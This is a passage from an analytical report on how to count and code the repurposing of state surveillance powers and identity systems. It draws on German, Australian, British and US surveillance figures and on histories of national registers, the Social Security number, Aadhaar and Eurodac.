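A power with a severity of 6 and strong safeguards (an M of 8, for example) scores 5.28. If the legislature removes most of the safeguards and M falls to 2, the score rises only to 5.82. The designers capped the effect of safeguards at 15 percent so that a secret search of a private computer with many safeguards couldn't score the same as a routine records request with few. The cap is sensible for comparing powers, but it makes the final score a poor way to detect safeguard rollbacks.

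The score isn't much better at detecting repurposing. The aim of the surveillance gets only 1 of the 31 weighting points for severity. The crime or interest that justifies using the power counts for a quarter of M, but the 15 percent cap limits its effect. A power could shift to a very different purpose and keep almost the same score.

The project's first results, published in 2025, covered more than 3,200 powers and rated most of them as moderately intrusive, according to the Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany’s security laws?* (2025). The project obtained much less data on actual use. heise online's *Monitoring* reported that the intelligence services supplied no figures, citing secrecy, and that many other agencies couldn't give precise ones. The worst gap for studying repurposing is that police case-management systems don't normally record which legal power an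 officer relied on, so researchers can't compare how a power was used with its permitted purpose. The state of Saarland has required police to state the legal basis in applications since 2021.

The institute put an interactive version online in May 2026. According to the Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency*, it lists 5,256 powers under the law as it stood at the end of 2025, and intrusiveness scores and figures on use are to follow. The total depends heavily on how finely researchers divide each provision, so the higher number doesn't mean that Germany created 2,000 powers in a few years. Kilchling and Ellebrecht give a figure of some 3,500 provisions and sub-provisions for the earlier work. Anyone who counts legal powers will face the same problem.

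A three-point scale is probably enough for a study of repurposing, provided coders record safeguards separately. A score of 1 could mean a brief check of limited records, and a 2 could mean a detailed picture of someone's private life or a substantial financial cost. A secret home search, access to private messages, or the loss of liberty or livelihood would score 3. Unlike the barometer, this scale also works for powers that don't collect data, such as the power to close a factory.

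### Checking that coders agree

Without a shared scale, even experts can disagree widely about severity. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law that made companies store everyone's telecommunications metadata. Kilchling and Ellebrecht recount that the majority called the interference with basic rights "particularly serious", while one dissenting judge called it minor.

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two coders, such as two people who each read the files on 100 power grants and decide whether anyone repurposed each power. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce.

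| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 10 | 6 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 80 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 grants. But the first coder says "yes" to 16 grants and the second to 14, so they would often agree on "no" even if they answered at random. The chance that both say "yes" is 0.16 × 0.14, or about 0.02, and the chance that both say "no" is 0.84 × 0.86, or about 0.72. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.745 before rounding. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

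(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often regard 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as strong, though these are only conventions. Correcting for chance agreement is important when repurposing is rare. If the second coder had answered "no" for all 100 grants, the two coders would still have agreed on 84 of them, but kappa would be 0.

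The disagreements also affect the base rate. One coder finds that 16 percent of grants were repurposed and the other finds 14 percent, but they agree on only ten of the repurposed grants and disagree about another ten. A careful researcher would report a range of 10 to 20 percent until the coders had reviewed the ten disputed files.

Kappa can't show which baseline is right. If one coder judged the 5,601 American warrants of 2012 by the text and another by the counter-terrorism justification, they would agree on only the 34 terrorism warrants, and kappa would be 0. If both used the justification, they could reach a kappa of 1 even if that was the wrong baseline. For severity scores, a weighted kappa counts a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 3.

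### A coding sheet

Coders should fill in one sheet for each new use of a power or change to it, before discussing the case with each other. They can answer "unclear" to any question, which is better than guessing. The last column applies the sheet to delayed-notice warrants in drug cases.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Law, public body and date | Patriot Act section 213; federal investigators; October 2001 |
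| Main baseline | Purpose in the legal text | Finding evidence of any federal crime |
| Second baseline | Purposes the government gave before the vote | Fighting terrorism; making existing practice uniform |
| Earlier practice | Uses before the statute, if any | Drug case reported in 1985 |
| Later use | What officials did, and the first year with evidence | Drug investigations; offence data from 2006 |
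| New purpose | Yes or no for each baseline | Text: no. Counter-terrorism justification: yes |
| Other scope changes | New users or target groups | None recorded |
| Depth | New methods or more revealing data | Probably phone, GPS and e-mail searches |
| Safeguards | Stronger or weaker, with dates | 2005: 30-day limit with extensions; new reporting duty |
| Route | Statute, order, court ruling or practice | Practice within the existing text |
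| Extent | Single, repeated or routine | Routine |
| Severity | 1 to 3 | 3 for a secret home search |
| Reversal | Date, and whether full or partial | None |
| Refused proposals | Date and what they would have changed | 2000: Congress dropped a similar provision |
| Gaps in the evidence | What the records leave out or mix together | Totals don't separate home searches from electronic tracking |

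## Counts from communications-data and other security powers

Australian councils have demanded phone and internet records to deal with traffic offences, illegal rubbish dumping, billposters and people who cut down trees without permission. They did so after a 2015 law that was supposed to limit access to about 22 law enforcement and security agencies. Councils and similar bodies were already getting such records before 2015, so these demands are not a clear case of function creep.

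### Australian metadata

The 2015 law made phone and internet companies keep metadata for two years. The government presented it as a national security measure, according to Murphy and Biddington (2015) in *Bills Digest no. 89 2014–15*, a briefing for members of parliament. Its formal objective also included public safety and "addressing crime".

The law also cut the number of agencies that could approve their own requests for metadata. Previously, any body could do this if its functions included administering a law that imposed fines or protected public revenue. More than 70 agencies used the power in the year to June 2013, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Authority to access stored communications and telecommunications data*, a chapter of a committee report on the bill. They included councils, the welfare agency Centrelink and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to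 Animals (RSPCA), a charity that enforces animal welfare law. The Attorney-General's Department told the committee that smaller, "non-traditional" bodies were increasingly getting data without external oversight, and that this could undermine public confidence.

The government later reported that the number of agencies accessing the data had fallen from 63 to 20. Communications Alliance (2019), the telecommunications industry's main association, replied that this was "demonstrably not the case". Many excluded bodies had switched to section 280(1)(b) of the Telecommunications Act 1997, which lets a company disclose data where another law requires or authorises it. A council with a legal power to demand documents could use it to demand phone records. The government's annual figures didn't include these requests.

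The number of bodies using this route is uncertain. Communications Alliance gave Parliament a list of "approximately 60" in November 2018 and another 27 in July 2019, which makes about 87. iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access* put the figure at over 100. The two lists have 107 lines in total, but the immigration department appears five times, and several other lines are police forces that the 2015 law allowed to have the data. Removing the police, the crime and corruption commissions, the border agencies, the corporate regulator and the obvious duplicates leaves roughly 70 bodies. The lists record who asked for data, not who received it, and Communications Alliance warned that they might be incomplete.

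Comparison with the years before 2015 gives little evidence that access spread. More than 70 agencies, including police forces, used the old power in a single year. The later lists contain roughly 70 bodies other than the police, but these accumulated over about four years. The Tax Office and the Department of Defence, which the Attorney-General's Department had named among the agencies losing automatic access, both appear on the later lists. Section 280 comes from a 1997 Act. Most of the later access is therefore probably old access that survived a reform intended to end it. Some bodies, such as the Veterinary Surgeons Board of Western Australia, may have been new, but checking that would require the full list of users from before 2015.

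The data did change, however, because companies now had to keep records that they might otherwise have deleted. If a council used one of those records to find a rubbish dumper, that was repurposing when judged against the government's national security justification. Hastie (2020), in *Parliamentary Speech*, quoted a finding by the committee he chaired that a wide range of agencies could get the retained data after the two years were up, if companies still had it. Nobody has published how often councils used records that would otherwise have been deleted. It may have been fairly rare, because 79 percent of requests under the official scheme were for data no more than three months old. If councils' requests were similar, companies would probably have had many of the records anyway.

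The safeguards also got weaker. Under the official scheme, an officer has to consider privacy before approving a request, and the agency has to keep records and report its figures. Bodies that use section 280 have none of these duties. A council that moved from the old system to section 280 therefore kept its access but no longer had to follow the reporting rules, which is close to a safeguard rollback, although nobody seems to have intended it. The lack of reporting duties is also why the 2013 count comes from an official report and the later one from phone companies.

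The Department of Home Affairs, which ran the scheme, denied that section 280(1)(b) was a loophole. That position is legally defensible, since the section openly refers to powers in other statutes. But the parliamentary committee that reviewed the scheme in 2020 expressed "considerable concern" that the situation had arisen, and disappointment at the department's lack of help in fixing it. The committee invited the bodies using the section to justify their access, but few replied and none of those convinced it. It recommended repealing the section and making the official scheme the only legal route to the data. It also wanted to limit that scheme to voluntary disclosures, missing people and offences that were serious or punishable by at least three years in prison.

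The government of the day didn't respond, according to Information Age's *Government acts to finally reform metadata regime*. Its successor accepted all but two of the 22 recommendations in February 2023. iTnews' *Gov to close long-running telco metadata loophole* reported that it promised to replace section 280(1)(b) with a provision limiting access to specified bodies, where access was necessary and proportionate. That promise is still the last documented step in late 2026, and Parliament's page for the inquiry lists nothing after the *Government Response* of 20 February 2023. A coder should leave the reversal field blank until there is an amending Act to cite, because the power can still be used until it is repealed.

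### British councils and two different powers

The Poole case became part of a wider debate about how often British councils spy on people. In its 2010 report *The Grim RIPA*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 surveillance operations by 372 councils over two years, roughly 2008 to 2010, or about one per council per month. Official figures suggest that this total is plausible. Government departments granted more than half of the 9,894 authorisations made outside law enforcement in 2008-2009. That leaves fewer than 4,947 for councils and other bodies, and Big Brother Watch's average of about 4,290 a year is below that number.

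In 2013, councils made only 0.3 percent of requests for communications data, the British legal term for metadata. Defenders of the councils could cite this much smaller figure, but both figures can be right because they concern different powers. The officer in Poole carried out directed surveillance, whereas officials can get communications data from a phone or internet company without leaving the office.

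The latest figures for both powers are in the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees about 600 public authorities.

| Power, 2024 | Authorisations to councils | Total | Councils' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications data | 418 | 345,567 | 0.12% |
| Directed surveillance | 206 | 5,814 | 3.5% |

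Dividing the councils' 206 directed surveillance authorisations by the 345,567 authorisations for communications data gives a meaningless 0.06 percent, because the two counts cover different powers. The correct total for directed surveillance depends on which bodies are included. The figure of 5,814 covers police, other public authorities, councils and prisons. IPCO also gives a total of 7,157, which presumably adds the intelligence agencies, and the councils' share of that total is 2.9 percent.

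Councils' use of the two powers has also moved in opposite directions. Council surveillance has fallen by about 95 percent since Big Brother Watch's count, likely because the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 required councils to get a magistrate's approval and mostly limited directed surveillance to offences punishable by at least six months in prison. But councils' communications-data authorisations almost doubled between 2020 and 2024, from 212 to 418. A campaigner or a minister could therefore cite accurate figures for only the trend that supported their case.

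Councils' small share of the total is also very weak evidence of whether they behave properly. Police and other law enforcement agencies received 332,033 of the communications-data authorisations in 2024, so councils could triple their use and still account for less than 0.4 percent. The 0.12 percent share is useful for comparing how much data different public bodies collect. To measure how often councils use the power for the wrong things, one would divide the number of council authorisations with an improper purpose by 418, but nobody has published the number with an improper purpose.

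Even an authorisation is a fairly loose unit for counting, since the 418 council authorisations covered about 2,400 items of data, an average of nearly six each. About 94 percent of these items concerned suspects, and most of the rest concerned victims, complainants or other relevant people. This is mildly reassuring about whom councils look up, but it doesn't show what the suspects were thought to have done.

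### What the British purpose figures measure

IPCO also publishes the legal purpose of communications-data authorisations, which is much closer to what a study of repurposing needs. The law allows seven purposes.

| Purpose, 2024 | Number | Share of recorded purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing or detecting crime | 267,162 | 80.0% |
| Preventing death or injury | 54,303 | 16.3% |
| National security | 10,734 | 3.2% |
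| Identifying a person | 980 | 0.3% |
| Public safety | 529 | 0.2% |
| Economic well-being | 74 | 0.02% |
| Possible miscarriages of justice | 8 | 0.002% |

Purposes other than crime, danger to life and national security add up to 1,591, or about 0.5 percent. Officials cited "economic well-being" 74 times in a year. These low counts should somewhat ease the worry that vague grounds like this one would come to dominate use of the power.

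For crime authorisations, IPCO also records the type of crime. Terrorism accounts for 1,368 of 351,211 entries (0.4 percent), drug offences for 32.6 percent and sexual offences for 15.9 percent. Against a counter-terrorism baseline, almost all police use of communications data counts as repurposing, as did almost all use of American delayed-notice warrants.

However, that baseline doesn't fit the law. Like RIPA, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which now governs communications data, was never limited to terrorism. A detective who uses phone records to find a rapist is using the power for one of its main purposes. The 0.4 percent figure is evidence that these aren't mainly anti-terrorism powers, but it doesn't show that the police repurposed an anti-terrorism power.

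The figure also understates how much of the work concerns terrorism, because the table of crime types leaves out authorisations for national security, many of which probably involve suspected terrorists. Even if all 10,734 of them did, terrorism would account for less than 4 percent of recorded purposes. One authorisation can also appear under several crime types, so there are 351,211 entries for 267,162 crime authorisations.

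The 0.5 percent isn't a repurposing rate either, since all seven purposes are lawful. Identifying an unconscious patient, for example, is a rare but proper use. Improper uses are more likely to be hidden among the 267,162 authorisations for crime, because an official who wanted the data for another reason would presumably choose the most ordinary purpose on the form. Poole council also gave crime as the purpose on its form. About a tenth of the crime entries are under "other" or "miscellaneous crimes against society", and an auditor could sensibly start with those.

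Refused and returned applications are also hard to use as a measure of function creep. IPCO's staff made 320,539 decisions on communications-data applications in 2024, rejecting 65 and sending 29,129 back for more work. The most common reason for sending one back, given 8,320 times, was that the applicant hadn't shown the data was necessary. Some of those applicants may have wanted data for a purpose the law doesn't allow. Others had probably just explained themselves badly, and IPCO doesn't count the two groups separately.

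Trends in these figures are even less reliable. In 2020 there were 306,976 recorded purposes for 251,866 authorisations, since an authorisation can have several purposes. In 2024 there were 333,790 purposes for 345,567 authorisations, so at least 11,777 authorisations had no purpose in the table. IPCO warns that public authorities categorise their authorisations differently, and it has corrected the figures for 2022 and 2023. The share of the four minor purposes rose from 0.3 percent in 2020 to 0.5 percent in 2024, which could reflect a real change or a change in how officials filled in the forms.

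### FBI searches of the Section 702 database

Section 702 of the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. It also picks up Americans' messages to those foreigners. The FBI can search its part of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address, and it has admitted improper searches. According to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, these included searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020.

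The number of searches has since fallen sharply, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The FBI's figures cover years running from December to November.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
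| FBI search terms for Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| CIA, NSA and National Counterterrorism Center search terms for Americans | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Foreigners targeted | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |

FBI searches fell by 90 percent in 2024 and rose by 34 percent in 2025. The fall may have happened because the FBI counted searches differently, because the rules changed, or because agents behaved differently under much the same rules.

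The FBI counted unique search terms in all three years, so a change in counting method doesn't explain the fall in 2024. An email address that agents searched for fifty times counted once. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives 2,964,643 searches for 2021 and 119,383 for 2022. The FBI began removing duplicates with its 2022 figures, so that change could explain some of the drop unless somebody recalculated the 2021 figure in the same way.

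The FBI used more than 51,000 fewer search terms in 2024 than in 2023. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center together roughly doubled theirs, but this added only about 4,000, so FBI agents didn't simply pass their searches to other agencies.

Congress changed the rules in April 2024 by passing the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. FBI staff now need a written justification and approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching Section 702 data for information about an American, and the Justice Department has to audit every such search. The FBI's system also leaves Section 702 data out of a search unless the user deliberately includes it. The act bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for legal duties to preserve evidence or hand it over in court cases.

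But searches had already halved between 2022 and 2023, before the Act, and some of the controls were also older than the Act. According to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the FBI introduced procedures in 2023 for dealing with improper searches, and Congress later wrote them into law. ODNI attributes the lower numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" among staff. That is the government's own explanation, but it is plausible, since an agent who has to write a justification and knows that an auditor will read it may well decide not to run the search. The rules and the caution came at the same time, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

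The rise in 2025 is less alarming because nearly all of it came from searches that returned no data. The FBI told Congress that about 38 percent of searches returned data in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025, which is roughly 2,100 searches in each year. A search that returns nothing still shows that an agent was interested in someone, but it reveals little about that person's life.

Some of the increase could also come from batch jobs, in which the FBI runs many searches at once. If one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. It ran 3,486 searches this way in 2025, more than the whole increase of 1,895. The FBI didn't have to report batch searches for 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

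None of these totals measures repurposing. An agent who searches for an American whom foreign hackers are attacking, for example, is using the database for foreign intelligence. Searches meant only to find evidence of a crime are much closer to repurposing, at least if the baseline is foreign intelligence. The FBI made 1,081 of them in 2025, all to meet its duty to disclose evidence in court cases. The 1,081 can't be expressed as a share of the 7,413 because only the first figure includes duplicates.

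The Act that restricted FBI searches also widened Section 702 by adding trafficking in synthetic drugs, opioids and cocaine to the definition of foreign intelligence and increasing the range of companies that have to help with collection. In February 2025 the court that supervises the programme rejected the government's first application to collect information on drugs, because the CIA's and NSA's rules for handling Americans' data weren't strict enough. It approved a revised version in April. The coding sheet should therefore record a partial reversal in 2024 for crime-only searches, stronger safeguards for searches of Americans' data, and drugs as a new purpose. The number of foreigners targeted also rose by 30 percent in two years, so anyone who looked only at FBI searches would wrongly think the whole programme had shrunk.

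### Rates per grant, per authority and per use

If each grant of power is counted once, these security powers seem to be repurposed often. The answers below use the statute or official rules as the main baseline for judging repurposing, and the public justification as the second.

| Grant | Repurposed against the text or rules? | Against the public justification? |
|---|---|---|
| Directed surveillance, Britain | Yes: Poole council | Unclear |
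| Communications data, Britain | Not in the published figures | Unclear |
| Retained metadata, Australia | No: section 280 allows disclosure | Probably: councils' minor offences |
| Section 702, United States | Probably: searches for protesters | Probably |

Two of the four powers count as repurposed when measured against their legal text, and the Australian one probably does too if departing from either baseline is enough. But 50 or 75 percent would be very misleading as a general rate, because these four powers are well known for the complaints about them.

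Counting authorities gives a less useful result. In Australia, roughly 70 bodies outside the official scheme asked for data, compared with about 22 inside it, but that ratio mostly reflects how many bodies kept access they already had. In Britain, IPCO publishes how many authorisations each sector received, but not how many of the 600 authorities went outside the permitted purposes.

Single uses present the same problem as the Poole authorisations. Britain and the United States both publish excellent counts of total uses, but neither publishes how many of those uses served a purpose outside the baseline.

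Even a tiny rate per use can produce a very high rate per grant. If each use has a probability p of being repurposed, and the uses are independent of each other, the probability that at least one of n uses is repurposed is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each authorisation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being repurposed, whichever power it falls under. Across Britain's 345,567 communications-data authorisations in 2024, the chance of at least one repurposing is 97 percent. Across the 206 council surveillance authorisations, it is 0.2 percent. These percentages are illustrative, because real uses aren't independent and one bad habit can affect a whole office. But in a count of powers repurposed at least once, a power that officials use constantly will still tend to look worse than one they use twice a year, even if its rules are just as good.

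## Counts from identity systems

The British government set up a population register in 1939 for three purposes, and by 1950 thirty-nine government agencies were using its records. Agar, in *Identity cards in Britain*, treats this as function creep, which it clearly was. The two figures don't show thirteenfold growth, though, because one counts purposes and the other counts agencies. Ten agencies that all check people's addresses before paying them a pension share one purpose, while the police alone might have several. Agar doesn't say how many agencies used the register in 1939, so the growth in agencies is also unknown.

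Identity systems are useful for studying repurposing because they often last for decades, and a new use usually leaves behind a dated law or order. Researchers can therefore estimate how long each system ran before officials first put it to a new use.

### The British registers of 1915 and 1939

In 1915 the War Cabinet was debating conscription but didn't know how many men were available to fight. The government registered the whole adult population, issued identity cards and soon counted 1,413,900 available men in England and Wales. Ministers then lost interest. People left their cards in pockets and drawers, and by July 1919 the government had stopped asking anyone to keep the register up to date. Agar mentions no later use of it, though a list of every adult in the country could presumably have helped many agencies.

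Sylvanus Percival Vivian, the Registrar-General who designed the 1939 system, had watched the 1915 card fail. In 1934 he wrote that a card without enough use of its own had to draw a "parasitic vitality" from established institutions, and he later tied the 1939 card to food rationing. People had to show their identity card at a local office at regular intervals to renew their ration book, so anyone who lost the card would soon be unable to claim rationed food legally. This gave people a strong reason to keep their cards and probably kept the addresses in the register fairly accurate. An accurate register was more useful to other agencies, and each agency that started asking for the card gave people another reason to carry it.

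Rationing was one of the three stated purposes, along with national service and national security, so tying the card to ration books wasn't repurposing. But it made repurposing much easier. People soon showed the card to open Post Office savings accounts and collect parcels, and officials used the records to check pension claims. Officials were supposed to disclose information from the register only in exceptional cases involving serious crime or national security, but they often agreed to requests about lesser matters. Agar gives no date for the first of these new uses, so the time to first repurposing is between zero and eleven years.

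The register's contents limited what anyone could do with it. One civil servant considered what would happen "if this country went communist or fascist" and concluded that the register would be a handy way to find a particular person. It would be much less useful for rounding up a group, because it didn't record who was Jewish, a Catholic priest or a member of a political party. But it could be used to find foreigners and people who had done a particular job.

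In 1950 a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock in north London on suspicion of speeding and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused, arguing that the register was a wartime measure that no longer applied. The magistrates and the appeal court disagreed, but he went unpunished. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that the demand was lawful but complained that the police now routinely demanded cards from motorists, although Parliament had passed the registration Act "for security purposes".

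The government abolished the card in 1952, but Willcock was probably only part of the reason. Agar thinks that Goddard's criticism and the gradual end of rationing together made the register unsustainable. Bellamy, who examined the files of all the departments involved for *Why no population register in peacetime?*, gives more weight to money and organisation. Minutes in those files show that a committee was already reviewing the register in December 1949, before the police stopped Willcock. According to Agar, officials estimated the register's net cost at £800,000 a year and the value of its services at between £522,000 and £722,000.

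The 1952 abolition is the clearest reversal among these systems, but it was incomplete. Officials had already begun using the register to create a central one for the new National Health Service. Agar thinks the health service could plausibly have replaced rationing as the institution that sustained the identity card.

### The American Social Security number

The US government created the Social Security number in 1936 only to track workers' earnings so that it could calculate their benefits. The Social Security Board, which ran the programme, promised that only government employees with duties under the Social Security Act would see the information on the application form. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009) says that state unemployment agencies began using the number to identify workers "almost from the start". This is a borderline case of function creep because unemployment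 officials had helped choose the number's format, objecting to digits that showed a worker's age, so the Board is unlikely to have been surprised that they used it.

In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the Social Security number in new systems for numbering people, but its use barely spread for 18 years. The text of the order alone is therefore a misleading guide to how quickly the number spread. The order, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number*, applied only when an agency head found it "advisable" to set up a new numbering system. Agencies with working paper records had little incentive to change them.

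The Civil Service Commission adopted the Social Security number for federal employees in 1961, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adopted it for taxpayers in 1962. Agencies were then moving their records onto computers and needed a unique number for each person, and most people already had a Social Security number. By 1997 there were 27 authorised uses, according to the Social Security Administration's *Report to Congress on Options for Enhancing the Social Security Card*.

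There seems to be no later official total. In 2003 the agency's inspector general told Congress that the number had become part of more government functions and financial transactions "than we could ever count" (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2003). The nearest thing to an update is *Social Security Numbers* (2017) by GAO, Congress's audit office, which surveyed 24 major federal agencies and found that all of them used the numbers. Because this is a count of agencies, comparing it with the 27 uses can't show growth or decline.

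Like the count of German surveillance powers, the 27 depends on how finely one divides the entries. In 1986, for example, Congress required taxpayers to give a number for each dependant aged five or over, then lowered the age to two in 1988 and to one in 1990. A coder could record these changes as three new uses or, more accurately, as one new purpose (checking tax claims for dependants) and two extensions to younger children.

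The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Number Chronology* helps to separate the 27 authorised uses by how they came about. Congress enacted many of them, including uses for draft registration (1981), blood donation (1988) and jury selection (1994). Agencies adopted others on their own, as the Treasury did for savings bonds in 1964 and the Defense Department did for military personnel in 1969. For taxes, Congress required taxpayers to supply an identifying number in 1961, the IRS chose the Social Security number a year later, and Congress wrote that choice into law in 1976.

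Private use needs a separate count. A 1970 law requires banks to collect customers' numbers, but video rental shops asked for them without anyone authorising or stopping them. In a 1988 government study, 81 percent of the public and private organisations that responded used the numbers routinely. A video shop has no public power to repurpose, so its use doesn't belong in the 27.

Congress began trying to limit the spread of the Social Security number in 1974, when the Privacy Act banned government agencies from denying people benefits for refusing to give their number. But the Act exempted any disclosure that a federal statute required, as well as older record systems whose rules already required the number. Two years later Congress let states demand the number for taxes, public assistance and driving licences.

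Later reversals were narrower. In 1999 Congress repealed a requirement to show the number on driving licences, and in 2004 it banned states from displaying it there. President George W. Bush made federal agencies' use of the number optional in 2008. That year the government's personnel office proposed a different identifier for federal employees, but withdrew the plan in 2010 because no such identifier was available.

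Removing the number is also expensive. The agency that runs Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, estimated in 2006 that taking it out of the Medicare identifier would cost over $300 million. By 2012 the estimate for removing it from the cards had risen to as much as $845 million.

In Britain, people had to show a card, whereas in the United States mainly the Social Security number spread to new uses. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2018) found no federal statute and only two regulations that required anyone to present a Social Security card. A count of occasions when Americans must show the card would therefore miss nearly all of the repurposing.

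### Aadhaar in India

India's Aadhaar system gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. *Digital identity architectures* (Mole, Chalstrey and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a "foundational" system, meaning that people can use one credential for most services. India issued the first numbers in 2010 but had no statute for the system until the Aadhaar Act of 2016. The Act's full title refers to the targeted delivery of subsidies, benefits and services.

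The number of welfare schemes that require Aadhaar is a poor measure of repurposing. A new scheme that uses Aadhaar to pay a cooking-gas subsidy falls within the purpose stated in the title of the Aadhaar Act. A thousand such schemes would make Aadhaar much harder to live without, but they could all still serve that original purpose.

The text of the Act was broader than its title. Section 57 allowed the state, companies and individuals to use the number to establish someone's identity for any purpose, under a law or contract. It is hard to find an identity check that would count as repurposing if that text is the baseline. The same difficulty arises with the American delayed-notice warrants. Judged by the title, the government added new purposes within about a year, when it began requiring Aadhaar for tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phone connections in 2017.

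In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act in *K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, but struck down the part of section 57 that let private companies use Aadhaar. It also struck down the requirements to use Aadhaar for bank accounts and phones, but kept the one for tax returns. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed. Rules issued in January 2025 let other private bodies apply for government approval to use it, for purposes as broad as "ease of living". A coder who stopped in 2018 would record a substantial reversal but miss that the government later undid much of it.

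### Eurodac

The European Union passed the founding regulation for Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, in December 2000, and the system started running in 2003. Asylum officials use it to check whether an applicant has already applied in another country, since EU rules make one country responsible for each application.

By 2009, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed giving the police access to the fingerprints in Eurodac. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) addressed the proposal that year in an opinion published as EDPS (2010). The Commission dropped the idea in 2010, partly to get the rest of the Eurodac reform adopted faster, then brought it back because police access had become part of a "balanced deal" in negotiations over asylum law. That deal isn't evidence that the police needed the fingerprints. In 2012 the EDPS asked for such evidence,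 including reliable statistics, and objected to reusing data just because somebody had already collected it.

Police access, which covers only terrorism and other serious crimes, became law in June 2013 and started in July 2015. That was ten years after the database started running if one counts to the law, or twelve if one counts to the start of access. The proposal withdrawn in 2010 also belongs on the coding sheet.

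Unlike the British and American systems, Eurodac has a yearly count of how often officials used it for the new purpose. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database, recorded 95 police searches by five countries in 2015. The agency's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* gives the later figures, which include searches by Europol, the EU's police agency. Searches peaked at 2,109 in 2023 and fell to 1,103 in 2025. The total for 2015 to 2025 is 9,257.

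Police searches made up about 0.1 percent of the fingerprint sets that authorities sent to Eurodac in 2025. National police forces ran 362 searches that year and got 35 matches. This suggests that police seldom use the database, but each search can affect many people because it compares one set of prints with millions. Eurodac held 7.1 million sets at the end of 2025. Police could not search about 1.6 million of them, mostly because the person had received protection at least three years earlier. A single fingerprint from a crime scene could therefore be compared with as many as 5.5 million sets.

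The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) widened the system again, adding to the purposes in its title that of identifying people staying in the EU illegally. Authorities were already checking such people's fingerprints against Eurodac to see if they had claimed asylum, and did so 283,879 times in 2025, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The new version began operating on 12 June 2026 and also stores facial images, according to the Council of the European Union. It takes data from children aged six and over, as Sud.ua's *Poland launched the updated Eurodac* reported, whereas the old minimum age was 14. The coding sheet should therefore show a new purpose, a new target group and deeper intrusion.

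### Why identifiers get reused

All these systems produced a reusable identifier, and whoever paid to create it also paid most of the cost of later uses. About 45,000 post offices helped register 35 million American workers by mid-1937. When the IRS wanted a number for every taxpayer 25 years later, most taxpayers already had one. Mole and colleagues add that it is difficult to constrain what an organisation does with data once it has collected it. They also point out that using a single number for many services makes databases easy to link, and give the example of Pakistan, which connected its national identity system to criminal databases.

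Reusable data isn't enough, though. The 1915 register had plenty and still fell out of use, because nothing in daily life kept people using their cards. The Social Security number barely spread in the 1940s and 1950s, despite a presidential order, because agencies would have had to redo their paper files. Officials seem to reuse an identifier when it is up to date and adopting it is easier than keeping their existing system. Computers made adoption the easier option for almost every agency at about the same time, which would explain why uses of the Social Security number multiplied in the 1960s.

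The same costs make reversal difficult. An agency can start asking for an existing number by adding a box to a form, but after thirty years it may have to rebuild its computer systems to stop. Britain could abolish its identity card fairly cheaply in 1952, partly because the register was kept on paper and already cost more than it was worth.

| System | Baseline | First new use with a date | Years elapsed | Count and unit | Reversal |
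|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British register, 1915 | Counting men available to fight | None in Agar's history | None in 4 years | No new purposes | Abandoned by 1919 |
| British register, 1939 | National service, national security, rationing | By 1950: savings accounts, pension checks, routine policing | At most 11 | 39 agencies (1950) | Abolished 1952 |
| Social Security number, 1936 | Tracking earnings for benefits | 1961: federal employees' records | 25 | 27 authorised uses (1997) | Partial: 1974, 1999, 2004, 2008 |
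| Aadhaar Act, 2016 | Subsidies, benefits and services | 2017: tax returns, bank accounts, phones | About 1 | No comparable count | Partial in 2018, loosened in 2019 and 2025 |
| Eurodac, 2003 | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | 2013: police access (first searches in 2015) | 10 to the law, 12 to first use | 9,257 police searches (2015–2025) | None; 2010 withdrawal was temporary |

The elapsed years depend on what counts as a new use and when counting starts. The Social Security number's 25 years would shrink to about one if use by state unemployment agencies counted as new, and Aadhaar's one year would grow to seven if it were measured from the first numbers issued in 2010. The choice of systems matters even more. Four of the five were repurposed, but, as with the four security powers, most of them are well known partly for that reason. Registers like the one from 1915 are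 easy to leave out of such a table because few people remember them.

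## From a list of cases to a rate, and the choice of reference class

Officials repurposed four of the five identity systems, but 80 percent would be a very poor estimate of the chance that the next one will be repurposed, because these five are famous and famous systems are a biased sample. Invented numbers are the easiest way to show how badly such selection can distort a rate.

### What gets onto the list

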